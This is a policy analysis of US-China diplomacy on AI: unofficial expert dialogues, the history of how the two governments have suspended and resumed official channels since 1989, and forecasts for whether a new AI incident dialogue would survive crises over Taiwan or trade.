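- **Beijing, 10–11 March 2024:** They recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross, and compared the task to Cold War cooperation against nuclear war, Silicon UK reported.
- **Venice, 5–8 September 2024:** They called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed an international body to coordinate it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also asks experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting.
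- **Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025:** They discussed misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.
- **London, 2026:** They warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported the meeting on 3 June.

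The statements can be bold because nobody has to carry them out. The Venice text, for example, suggests that countries could make market access depend on meeting global AI safety standards, which goes far beyond anything the US and China have agreed to.

### Retired officers, AI companies and party officials

Another series, focused on military AI, met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, took part. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes him and an unnamed former senior official, who said that the Chinese participants had first wanted to discuss broad principles. The Americans responded with hypothetical cases, such as a weapon from "Green-Land" that kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a fault in its algorithm.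 In a tense relationship, nobody would believe this was an accident unless the two militaries had already done a lot of work on safety standards.

The group was drafting guidelines for testing such weapons and for investigating accidents. It probably produced the model practices for testing military AI that CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, published in December. Those practices came out of nearly two years of discussion among American, Chinese and international delegations. If this group did produce them, its work began around early 2023, when China was refusing calls from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

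Staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to a Financial Times report that Il Sole 24 Ore summarised. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The American developers were therefore not talking to their direct competitors.

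Two broader dialogues also cover AI. At the eighth meeting of one, in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, former officials and experts discussed chips and AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that they agreed on recommendations. The other is a "Track 1.5" dialogue, which mixes officials with private participants. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society hosted its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with about 40 people (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*). Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) reported that AI was on the agenda. The meeting took place three weeks after China sanctioned seven American companies.

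### Which meetings went ahead

| Period | Official talks | Unofficial meetings on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2022 to November 2023** | China had cancelled three military channels | AI companies in Geneva, July and October 2023; IDAIS at Ditchley Park, October 2023 |
| **June 2024 to January 2025** | No second AI round; arms control talks suspended from July | IDAIS in Venice, September 2024 |
| **February to October 2025** | Tariff war, then truces; AI talks had lapsed | Brookings–Tsinghua round due in Munich, February; IDAIS in Shanghai, July; digital economy group in Beijing, October |
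| **November 2025 to August 2026** | Trade truce, but still no official AI talks | IDAIS in London; Track 1.5 in Beijing, August |

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is harder to date because its organisers usually report how many rounds they have held rather than when they held them. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, eleven by January 2025 and fourteen by June 2026, so the dialogue clearly outlasted the official AI talks. There is less evidence for 2022–23, but Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, joined the group working on the glossary in September 2023, so some work was under way before the Woodside summit reopened the military channels.

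The dialogue moved online for a time because of the pandemic, not a political dispute. Meserole thought it survived the move partly because the participants already knew one another from dinners and side conversations.

None of the organisers describes dropping a meeting over an official freeze. This is limited evidence that meetings continued, because people who meet privately have little reason to announce a cancellation. No published meeting date falls in the five weeks of spring 2025 when tariffs stood above 100 percent. In 2022 China suspended only official channels, so scholars who kept meeting were not defying the suspension.

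### Why they could continue, and what could stop them

R. David Edelman, one of the Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" about what such talks produce. Because no government signs anything, a foreign ministry protesting over Taiwan can let the talks continue without appearing to back down. Stopping them would also do little harm to the other side.

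Brookings and Tsinghua also chose neutral countries for their meetings. That probably helped, but it cannot have been essential, since IDAIS met in Beijing and Shanghai. The digital economy group also met in Beijing, less than three weeks after Trump threatened China with a further 100 percent tariff.

Either government can still quietly stop an unofficial meeting, because travellers need visas and academics at Chinese state universities usually need approval to attend meetings abroad. Talks can also depend on government money. A US defence agency paid for almost all of an earlier Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons, and the Chinese partners were think tanks affiliated with the military and the foreign ministry (Pacific Forum, 2024), so either government could have ended the dialogue with an internal decision. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is privately funded, which protects it from an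 American budget cut but not from a Chinese refusal to let participants travel.

Official disputes affected the discussions even when the meetings went ahead. Xiao said that more sanctions made the dialogue harder and that tension had limited its progress. Americans have also become more reluctant. In May 2026 Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* carried a complaint that it was increasingly hard to bring senior Western figures into AI talks with China.

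The experts also cannot supply information that a government keeps secret. In 2022 CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* argued that Washington knew very little about how China's military tested its AI or tried to prevent accidents, because the Chinese military did not want to talk. A retired American general can explain American testing to Chinese scholars, but the scholars may not know how China's military does its testing, or may not be free to say. Bunn (2025), a Harvard specialist on nuclear weapons, writes that officials on both sides need a decision from the top before they can negotiate. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly called official talks important in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), because they show that Beijing has approved the subject.

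### Did officials use the experts' ideas?

One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the Woodside agenda without unofficial talks, because officials had to be comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their presidents. This explanation is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and had an interest in the talks appearing influential. The American team's contact with government is better documented. The team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

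The official talks in Geneva are evidence against any strong claim that unofficial dialogue prepares governments for official talks. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had met nine times, and its organisers had published a list of subjects for the two governments, starting with human oversight of military AI. The delegations still arrived expecting different conversations. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, later called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

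The best evidence that these talks influenced the two governments is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, which endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, Brookings had reported that its American and Chinese experts agreed that humans must control the final decision. China had never made this statement before Lima, according to NHPR (2024). Kahl said the group was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not say that they had got it from the group.

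The unofficial talks did not necessarily lead to the agreement, since Washington had already adopted the principle and was pressing China to do the same. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) credits the agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy" and does not mention the experts in that account. The talks may still have helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the idea, and by giving those experts time to explain it in Beijing. But no published memo or official's recollection shows that this happened.

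The official agenda of 2026 also resembles what the experts had been discussing. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May the new talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. In 2024, Brookings suggested that the governments discuss AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids and the release of dangerous pathogens. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao proposed better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions on safety testing. Both subjects were on the official agenda by November.

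Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, had suggested extending the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. He thought experts could begin by working out which systems to include. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen is broader than Sun's proposal, but it doesn't specify which systems it covers.

These similarities show that the experts had usable ideas before the governments acted, but officials could have arrived at them independently. Governments have long used hotlines to guard against accidents, and the Americans had proposed one in the 2023 nuclear arms control talks. Officials in both capitals could also see that AI was getting better at hacking. The experts' influence on the 2026 agenda is plausible but undocumented. The case for it is weaker than the case for their influence on the presidents' agreement in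 Lima, because the experts had recorded their own agreement on the same principle months earlier.

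## What sets off a suspension and what ends it

Between 1989 and 2024, Beijing made nine major cuts in official contact with Washington, and Washington made six. The table counts days from the date a government acted or, if that date is unclear, from the event that provoked the cut. It follows Kan for military meetings up to 2012. It leaves out the dialogues that lapsed after 2017 and refusals of single port visits.

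| Date | Trigger | Who cut | What stopped | What continued | Days until first resumed meeting | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 June 1989** | Tiananmen killings | US | Arms sales, senior military visits, high-level diplomacy | Secret envoys | At least 1,610 (Pentagon official in Beijing) | Clinton's decision to re-engage |
| **22 May 1995** | Visa for Lee Teng-hui | China | Senior military visits, missile and nuclear talks | Foreign ministers' meetings, mapping work | 176 (Nye in Beijing) | Presidents met in New York |
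| **22 March 1996** | Chinese missiles near Taiwan | US | Chinese defence minister's visit | Medical and mapping exchanges | 258 (the visit itself) | Presidents met in Manila |
| **10 May 1999** | Belgrade embassy bombing | China | Senior military exchanges, security talks | Air traffic control talks | 259 (senior defence talks) | Compensation, trade deal |
| **8 May 2001** | EP-3 collision | US | Ship visits, most exchanges | Maritime safety talks | 580 (senior defence talks) | Presidents met in Texas |
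| **3 October 2008** | $6.46 billion arms package | China | Some military meetings, non-proliferation talks | Anti-piracy coordination | 147 (defence policy talks) | New US president |
| **30 January 2010** | $6.39 billion arms package | China | Senior military visits, security talks | Economic dialogue | 314 (senior defence talks) | Preparations for Hu's state visit |
| **21 September 2011** | $5.85 billion arms package | China | Pacific commander's visit, band tour, two exercises | Main defence talks | 278 (Pacific commander's visit) | Chinese defence minister's US visit |
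| **May 2018** | Weapons on South China Sea islands | US | Invitation to RIMPAC exercise | Defence policy and maritime safety talks | Not restored by 2024 | None |
| **22 September 2018** | US sanctions over Russian weapons | China | Joint staff talks, navy chief's trip | Diplomatic and security dialogue, a month late | Unclear (rescheduled for 2019) | Unclear |
| **July to December 2020** | Hong Kong security law, spying and propaganda charges | US | Fulbright exchanges, Houston consulate, five travel programmes | Crisis lines | Fulbright and consulate not restored by January 2025 | None |
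| **5 August 2022** | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China | Eight kinds of contact | Trade talks, summit preparations | 101 (climate), 521 (defence policy) | Presidents met in Bali, then Woodside |
| **3 February 2023** | Chinese balloon | US | Blinken's trip | Blinken's contact with Wang Yi | 135 (the trip itself) | Sullivan met Wang in Vienna |
| **4 February 2023** | US shot down the balloon | China | Calls and meetings between top defence officials | Blinken's contact with Wang Yi | 320 (top officers' video call) | Presidents met at Woodside |
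| **17 July 2024** | Arms sales of about $1 billion | China | Arms control talks | Defence policy, drug and climate talks | Not resumed by January 2025 | None |

In 2010 an unofficial meeting of retired American and Chinese officers, the Sanya Initiative, also fell through when China cut off contacts over the arms sale to Taiwan. The group eventually met that October, before the senior defence talks resumed.

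### How long the suspensions lasted

Of the eight channels China cut in 2022, climate talks were the first to reopen. China announced the suspension on 5 August, and 101 days later, on 14 November, Biden and Xi agreed to resume contact. John Kerry confirmed the return of formal talks on 16 November, so the suspension lasted 103 days by a stricter count.

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks took much longer to resume. The next round began at the Pentagon on 8 January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). That was 521 days after 5 August 2022.

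That figure overstates how far the suspension delayed the talks. The previous round took place in September 2021 (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024), about ten months before China cancelled the next one. The sixteen rounds between December 2006 and September 2021 were about a year apart on average, so a seventeenth would have been due around September 2022. It took place about fifteen months late.

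Some earlier suspensions caused even less delay. The two governments held defence policy talks at the end of February in both 2008 and 2009, so the suspension in between did not delay the yearly talks. Senior defence talks took place in June 2006, December 2007, June 2009 and December 2010. These were all about eighteen months apart, although the second and third gaps included suspensions over arms sales and the first included only a few minor refusals. The talks might have been more frequent without the suspensions, since the two sides then met every December from 2010 to 2012.

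The long break in top-level military contact began with the balloon incident, not in August 2022. Arab News' *US-China conclude two days of military talks in Washington* (2024) described the December 2023 video call between the two countries' top officers as the first senior military communication since August 2022, but Lloyd Austin had met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia in November 2022.

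### Taiwan disputes without a new suspension

A list of suspensions cannot by itself explain what causes them, because it leaves out the provocations that China answered in other ways. Several recent ones were at least as serious on paper as the arms sales of 2024:

- **August 2019:** The Trump administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16 fighters to Taiwan for about $8 billion. Taiwan had wanted such aircraft since 2006.
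- **August 2020:** Alex Azar, the US health secretary, visited Taipei. He was the highest-ranking American official to visit since Washington switched recognition to Beijing in 1979.
- **April 2023:** Kevin McCarthy, the Speaker of the House, met President Tsai Ing-wen in California.
- **August 2023:** William Lai (Lai Ching-te), then Taiwan's vice-president, stopped in New York and San Francisco on a trip to Paraguay.
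- **November and December 2024:** Lai, by then president, stopped in Hawaii and Guam on a tour of the Pacific.

In some of these cases, China's failure to suspend anything is weak evidence of restraint, because there was little left to suspend. When McCarthy met Tsai, seven of the eight channels China had cut over Pelosi's visit were still closed, and China's defence ministry was refusing calls from Austin. By the time of Azar's visit, the four dialogues set up in 2017 had lapsed, and Washington was itself closing programmes.

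The F-16 sale is better evidence because China was holding trade talks and regular military meetings with the United States at the time, and could have suspended either. The trade talks instead produced an agreement in January 2020, and officials held the defence policy talks in person that same month.

Lai's stops in Hawaii and Guam are also informative because China had plenty of cooperation it could cut by then. Defence officials had met in Beijing on 14 and 15 September for the eighteenth round of policy talks, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, and cooperation on drugs and climate had resumed. The August 2023 stop is an intermediate case. Most military channels were closed, but China was receiving American cabinet members, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo arrived less than two weeks after Lai left San Francisco.

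When President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan in 1992, the United States was still suspending military visits over Tiananmen, which limited what China could cut in response. According to a history cited by Kastner and colleagues, Chinese generals wanted a strong response but Deng Xiaoping overruled them. Scholars disagree about whether China retaliated by cooperating less on limiting weapons proliferation or used the sale as an excuse for what it would have done anyway.

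In April 2001, three weeks after the EP-3 collision, President George W. Bush approved Taiwan's requests for destroyers, submarines and anti-submarine aircraft. China's response was muted. US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who was already reviewing military exchanges with China, restricted them himself two weeks later.

### The size of the sale, and who governs Taiwan

The F-16 sale of 2019 and the record package of December 2025 did not lead to the longest suspensions, despite their size. The party governing Taiwan, also shown in the table, is a better guide to how harshly China responds than the price of the sale. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) leans further towards formal independence than the Kuomintang (KMT).

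| Sale | Value or contents | Party governing Taiwan | Talks China cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1992** | 150 F-16s | KMT | Military visits were already suspended |
| **April 2001** | Destroyers, submarines, aircraft | DPP | None |
| **October 2008** | $6.46 billion | KMT | Some military meetings, non-proliferation talks |
| **January 2010** | $6.39 billion | KMT | Senior military visits, security talks |
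| **September 2011** | $5.85 billion | KMT | A few visits and exercises |
| **August 2019** | About $8 billion | DPP | None |
| **December 2023 to June 2024** | About $1 billion | DPP | Arms control talks |
| **December 2025** | $11.1 billion | DPP | None known |

The dollar value of a US arms sale to Taiwan is a poor predictor of whether China will suspend cooperation. The two most expensive sales led to no known suspension, and the cheapest group of sales led to one. The packages of 2008, 2010 and 2011 differed in value by only about a tenth, yet China's responses ranged from postponing a band tour to halting senior military visits.

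Kastner and colleagues' game-theoretic model predicts that larger arms sales will bring stronger retaliation, so these cases count against it. The model also predicts that China will retaliate more strongly when the KMT governs Taiwan, even though China gets on better with the KMT. This second prediction is stranger, but it has held up better.

China risks less by testing American resolve with heavy sanctions when the KMT governs Taiwan than when the DPP does. If the sanctions fail, they will reveal how much Washington cares about Taiwan. A DPP government might use that knowledge to claim more of the status of an independent state, but a KMT government probably would not.

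Kastner and colleagues published this model in 2013, and the large sales of 2019 and 2025 fit it. The three suspensions of 2008 to 2011 also fit, but they were already known when the model was developed. The suspension of arms control talks in 2024 does not fit, because the DPP was in power, and neither does Deng's restraint in 1992. The pattern could also have other causes. Donald Trump was president during the 2019 and 2025 sales, and he valued most of the talks that China could have suspended less than Biden did.

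The model also implies that China should threaten more when it thinks Washington is not strongly committed to Taiwan, because the threat is then more likely to work. A president who calls arms for Taiwan a bargaining chip gives Beijing a reason to doubt the strength of that commitment.

### Rank, publicity and novelty

The rank of the people involved explains some of the strongest responses. Lee Teng-hui was Taiwan's president, and Chinese officials stressed that Pelosi ranked third among American officials. But McCarthy held the same office as Pelosi when he met Tsai, and Azar was in the executive branch, which Beijing holds responsible for policy on Taiwan.

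The location may have mattered in McCarthy's case, since he stayed in California, but it does not explain what happened in 1995 or 1997. In 1995, Lee's visit to the United States set off the crisis. In 1997, Newt Gingrich visited Taiwan as Speaker, yet General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went to China that spring as the guest of its top officer. Jiang Zemin was due in Washington that October and had reason to keep relations calm.

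Gingrich's visit is also evidence against novelty as an explanation, since Beijing had more reason to treat a Speaker's visit as a new step in 1997 than in 2022. Azar's visit set a precedent too, whereas the 2008 arms package continued a practice Beijing had protested for decades. Novelty does help explain the case of Lee's visa, which reversed what the secretary of state had told China a month earlier, though the surprise may have mattered more than the precedent.

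The evidence for publicity as a trigger is stronger, at least for arms sales. *Chinese Reactions to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2012), by the US-Taiwan Business Council and the Project 2049 Institute, identifies the formal notice to Congress as the main trigger for Chinese retaliation. Earlier steps, such as giving Taiwan price data, rarely provoke it. Both organisations favour arms sales, but the dates in the first table support this finding.

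The two groups also criticise the practice, begun in 2008, of saving up arms sale notices and sending them to Congress together. Officials apparently hoped this would limit retaliation, but it gave China months to lobby against an expected sale. Before 2001, Washington held yearly arms talks with Taiwan and notified Congress of sales throughout the year.

China may also react less when it knows a sale is coming. In 2011 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that Washington had given Beijing a "heads-up" about the F-16 upgrade. The administration quickly denied it, but the two groups thought Panetta was telling the truth. If he was, the warning might help explain why China's response to that sale was the mildest of the three. It would also have come close to breaking President Ronald Reagan's 1982 assurance to Taiwan that Washington would not consult China before deciding on arms sales.

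Publicity still cannot explain everything. The sales of 2019 and 2025 were front-page news.

### The political calendar and public anger

Chinese leaders might be less able to overlook an insult when their own positions are at stake, but the evidence is mixed. China responded unusually broadly to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, shortly before Xi sought a third term as party leader at that autumn's congress. But it responded mildly to the 2011 arms sale, even though another congress was approaching and a change of leader was due. China also suspended contacts in 1995, 1999 and 2010, when no party congress was close.

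Public anger is no better a predictor. Kastner and colleagues report that about 95 percent of respondents to a poll on a Chinese military affairs website wanted a tough response to the 2011 sale. People who vote on such sites are not typical of the public, but even with this vocal group demanding toughness, the leadership only postponed a few visits and kept the main defence talks going.

### Upcoming summits and other penalties

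China seems more restrained when a summit is approaching. The truce and Trump's planned trip to Beijing gave China a reason to respond to the December 2025 Taiwan arms package by sanctioning arms makers rather than suspending talks. In 2011, too, a visit was approaching, with Xi due in Washington within five months.

A planned summit seems to protect the channels needed to arrange it, and perhaps trade, but not all other cooperation. China imposed the August 2022 suspensions only eight days after Biden and Xi agreed to arrange a meeting, but it still went ahead with preparations for the meeting. It also halted the arms control talks four months before Xi met Biden in Lima.

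The explanation that has gained the most support recently is that China has other penalties available. *China's Response to U.S. Arms Sales to Taiwan from 2021 to 2025* (Setiawan and Indrawati, 2026) describes a shift from diplomatic measures to legal and economic ones. China now routinely sanctions American arms companies, which it only threatened to do in 2010. The US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute doubted in 2012 that such sanctions would hurt much, because the big defence firms did little business in China, but that also means Beijing loses little by imposing them.

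China sometimes uses several penalties together instead of choosing one. In July 2024 it sanctioned six American companies and five days later suspended arms control talks. In August 2022 it combined missile launches, sanctions on Pelosi and the eight countermeasures.

No single factor explains every case. The best explanation probably combines a public act that Beijing sees as a challenge over Taiwan with a channel that Washington wants more than Beijing does. This explains why China chose to suspend missile talks in 1995, military visits in 2010 and climate talks in 2022. It also helps explain why China cut so little under Trump. Lai's stops in Hawaii and Guam are the exception, because they were public and China left open channels that the Biden administration valued. But Biden's term was nearly over, so China would have gained little by suspending them.

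Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because fifteen American and Chinese cutoffs are too few to separate so many explanations, which often predict the same outcome. Kastner and colleagues deduce their game's results from assumptions and don't test them on data. The largest dataset mentioned so far has 67 cases of Chinese coercion, but it covers many countries and mixes cut contacts with trade sanctions and military threats. It shows that China used force in half of its cases of coercion over major security disputes in the 1990s and much less often afterwards.

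### How Chinese and American cutoffs differ

Taiwan triggered six of the nine Chinese cutoffs. The other three followed the embassy bombing, sanctions on a military department and the shooting down of the balloon. The six US cutoffs had more varied causes, from the Tiananmen killings to the placement of weapons on reefs, and only one, the visit postponed in 1996, concerned Taiwan.

Chinese cutoffs are more likely to end than American ones. For seven of them, the return to military talks or visits can be dated, and it came after 147 to 521 days, with a median of 278. Two American cutoffs ended just as quickly, but each had only postponed one visit. The other four lasted much longer. Senior military talks took 580 days to resume after the EP-3 collision, and military exchanges took more than four years to restart at all after Tiananmen. China was still excluded from RIMPAC in 2024, and Biden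 never restored the Fulbright exchanges.

This difference is partly legal. Congress wrote the 1989 arms ban and the exclusion from RIMPAC into law, whereas China's leaders can reopen a channel on their own authority. The two governments also suspend cooperation for different purposes. Beijing generally withdraws talks that it expects to offer again later, and American officials have repeatedly travelled to China to ask for them. In 2018 and 2020, Washington mostly ended activities that the administration no longer thought worthwhile, so it had no reason to restore them.

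Washington had something to bargain with after 2001. Chinese officers wanted Rumsfeld to visit because they would have regarded it as the full resumption of military relations. He waited until October 2005 to go, but he had set no condition for ending the restrictions, which made it hard to use them to get anything in return.

Classifying a cutoff by the government that announced it can also hide what the other government did. After the EP-3 collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get China's foreign ministry or military to answer or return his calls, even though he had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew many senior Chinese officers. China stopped talking at the worst moment of the crisis, weeks before the Pentagon restricted exchanges.

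### Do summits reopen channels?

Judging by the timing, presidential meetings appear to end suspensions. In 1995 a Pentagon official arrived in Beijing to restart military dialogue 21 days after Bill Clinton met Jiang. In 1996 China's defence minister made his postponed visit after another presidential meeting. In 2002 senior defence talks resumed 45 days after George W. Bush met Jiang in Texas, and climate talks reopened when Biden met Xi in Bali.

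The Woodside summit is the clearest example of a summit ending a suspension. The two countries' top officers spoke 36 days after it, and the defence policy talks resumed after 54. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) describes those meetings as carrying out the leaders' decision. *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* (U.S. Air Force) gives the same sequence, with the maritime safety talks last.

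The two governments' different approaches to military relations may explain this order. In 1999 researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American military research organisation, found that the Americans started with practical contact between lower-ranking officers and hoped that agreement on strategy would follow, while the Chinese wanted agreement at the top first. If Chinese officers need a decision from above before they can meet Americans, a summit is an obvious occasion for one.

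But officials had usually done much of the work before the presidents met. Peter Tarnoff negotiated in Beijing two months before the New York meeting of 1995. In July 1996, well before the presidents met in Manila, the two governments announced that the Chinese defence minister would visit that year. A senior Pentagon official went to Beijing in June 2002 to discuss restarting exchanges. In 2022 Kerry and Xie Zhenhua were already talking informally in Egypt. Wang Yi later went to Washington to prepare for the Woodside meeting.

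Sometimes channels reopened before the leaders met. China invited Robert Gates to Beijing in January 2011 partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu's state visit later that month. In November 2018 the two governments held their delayed security dialogue three weeks before Trump and Xi met in Argentina. Blinken made his postponed trip in June 2023, five months before Biden and Xi met in Woodside. In these cases the prospect of a summit may have reopened the channel, which would reverse the usual account of cause and effect.

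The defence policy talks of February 2009 fit neither version well. David Sedney failed to restart exchanges in December 2008 but succeeded ten weeks later, after Barack Obama had taken office. The change of president let Beijing resume talks without appearing to forgive Obama's predecessor.

Summits can also fail to reopen a channel. At Bali, Biden and Xi restored climate talks but left the three military channels closed until they met again a year later. Their 2024 meeting in Lima did not reopen the arms control talks, even though they agreed there that humans should control nuclear weapons.

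A planned summit may keep a channel closed for longer. Beijing refused Blinken's requests for military talks in June 2023, then agreed to them when Xi met Biden that November. If it refused in June so that Xi could offer the talks at the summit, the summit delayed their resumption as well as bringing it about. But nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows when it decided to resume them.

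## Could the AI dialogue survive a similar shock?

American and Chinese officials have held one session of the new AI dialogue, in New York in September 2026, and no crisis has tested it yet. Any forecast therefore has to be based on how the two governments set it up and how they treated similar channels in earlier disputes.

### What protects the dialogue and what exposes it

The AI dialogue's best protection is being part of the trade talks. China made six major cuts to cooperation with the US over Taiwan between 1995 and 2024, and none of them stopped trade talks. The rounds led by Scott Bessent and He Lifeng have also outlasted the Affiliates Rule, China's rare-earth controls and a threatened 100 percent tariff. If Beijing treats AI as a trade issue, a dispute over Taiwan probably won't affect the dialogue, but a dispute over tariffs could stop it.

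Beijing may not keep the AI dialogue separate from other disputes. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called contact on AI "integral" to a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His wording ties the dialogue to the whole relationship, including Taiwan. If the ministry wanted to halt the AI talks after an arms sale, it could say that Washington had failed to show respect.

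The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", Ng reported. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva talks did not survive the last change of president. Even Trump's support has limits. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither remark rules out an alert line, but a White House with these views might not try hard to save the talks.

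The published procedure contains little detail. Before the September summit, Washington proposed alerts for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats, according to Stan. Bessent later spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, EconoTimes reported. These could be different thresholds. A model that corrupted patient records at several hospitals would have caused a serious incident, but not necessarily a national security threat. By early December, no public document had settled which threshold applied, who would staff the line or what a government had to do after receiving an alert.

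The two governments have kept talking through disputes about AI itself, though a dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test. In mid-November a reporter asked whether an AI supply-chain agreement between Washington and nine other countries would affect the Shenzhen summit. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, criticised exclusive "small circles" but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

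### If Washington approves the withheld arms package

The closest precedent is the $11.1 billion Taiwan arms package of December 2025. Trump and Xi were both in office, a trade truce was in force and a summit was approaching. China responded with military drills and sanctions on arms makers, but is not known to have suspended any talks.

Military contact would probably suffer first this time. Beijing has already held up Elbridge Colby's visit over the $14 billion package, and it could easily stop work on the two militaries' unfinished memorandum on crisis communication. The AI dialogue would more likely continue, perhaps after a postponed session.

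China might be less restrained than it was in 2025. It had no AI dialogue to cut then, because the Geneva talks had lapsed. Trump has also withheld the current arms package for months and called arms for Taiwan a possible bargaining chip. Kan attributed China's anger in 2010 to American delays that had led Beijing to expect a compromise. If Trump now approved the whole package, Beijing might feel that he had broken an understanding, even if he never promised anything.

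The dialogue would also be in more danger if Trump announced the sale after the Miami meeting with no further summit planned, because the prospect of a summit seems to restrain China. Splitting the package into smaller sales would reduce the danger.

It is fairly safe to infer that military contact would suffer first, because China cut it after the Taiwan arms sales of 2008, 2010 and 2011. The prediction that the AI dialogue would survive is much less certain because it rests mostly on one case.

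### If the trade truce ends without renewal

A missed deadline might mean little by itself, because both governments tend to extend the truce close to the deadline. China announced the latest extension on 9 November, the day before the truce was due to expire, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). In a report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters expected the next extension to wait for the Miami summit.

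Serious trouble would start if either side reinstated the measures it had suspended. China's rare-earth package of October 2025 is paused only until 10 January 2027, and Washington could revive the Affiliates Rule. New measures could also upset the truce. Reuters mentioned a Senate bill to revoke China's normal trade status and a possible rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

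The best guide to what would stop first is September 2018, when China called off a round of trade talks as new American tariffs were about to take effect. If it did the same while the AI dialogue was still held as part of the trade rounds, the AI session would be cancelled too, even if neither government had any complaint about AI.

The tariff war of 2025 is a better guide to what would happen next. Bessent and He met in Geneva about a month after tariffs peaked, because each side needed talks to get the other's tariffs lowered. The AI session would probably return when the trade talks did, within weeks or a few months, but negotiators might drop it to leave more time for tariffs and rare earths.

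Two trade wars are not much evidence, but the firmest of these forecasts is that AI talks would stop if a trade round were cancelled, because that forecast depends mainly on where the talks take place. It is much harder to predict how long they would stay suspended.

### If a senior American official visits Taiwan

The best precedent for a cabinet member's visit to Taiwan is Health Secretary Alex Azar's trip to Taipei in August 2020. China announced no suspension then, but most of the regular dialogues had already lapsed. A cabinet member would need Trump's approval to go now, and he might not want to give it, since he has held back the $14 billion arms package during a year of meetings with Xi.

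A visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the House is easier to imagine. Democrats won control of Congress in November's midterm elections, and Trump would have less influence over a Democratic Speaker than Biden had over Nancy Pelosi, a fellow Democrat. The best guide is August 2022, when China cut military and civilian channels after Pelosi's visit but left trade alone.

Military talks would again be the most likely to stop first. Whether the AI dialogue stopped too would depend on whether Beijing saw it as closer to trade or to the climate talks. It resembles the climate talks in that AI risk concerns the whole world, Washington asked for part of the arrangement, and Beijing would lose little in the short run by halting it. But the AI dialogue has taken place within trade negotiations that China wants to continue.

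China seems more likely to formally suspend the AI dialogue after a visit like Pelosi's than after an arms sale, because no other dispute has led it to cut so much civilian cooperation. Confidence in this should be low, since China did nothing comparable after Newt Gingrich visited as Speaker in 1997, and it has never had to decide what to do with a global-risk dialogue held inside trade talks. If China did suspend the AI talks, they might reopen at the next meeting between the presidents, as the climate talks did after 101 days.

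### When nobody answers the incident line

An article in Lawfare argues for an AI incident hotline because prevention can fail, so governments also need ways to contain incidents. But a hotline can fail even if nobody suspends it.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's preview of research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the EP-3 collision in 2001. It also notes that China left the telephone link between the defence ministries unused during Pelosi's visit and the balloon incident. Even in normal times, officials need to give 48 hours' notice to set up a call on that link, and malicious software can spread around the world in much less time.

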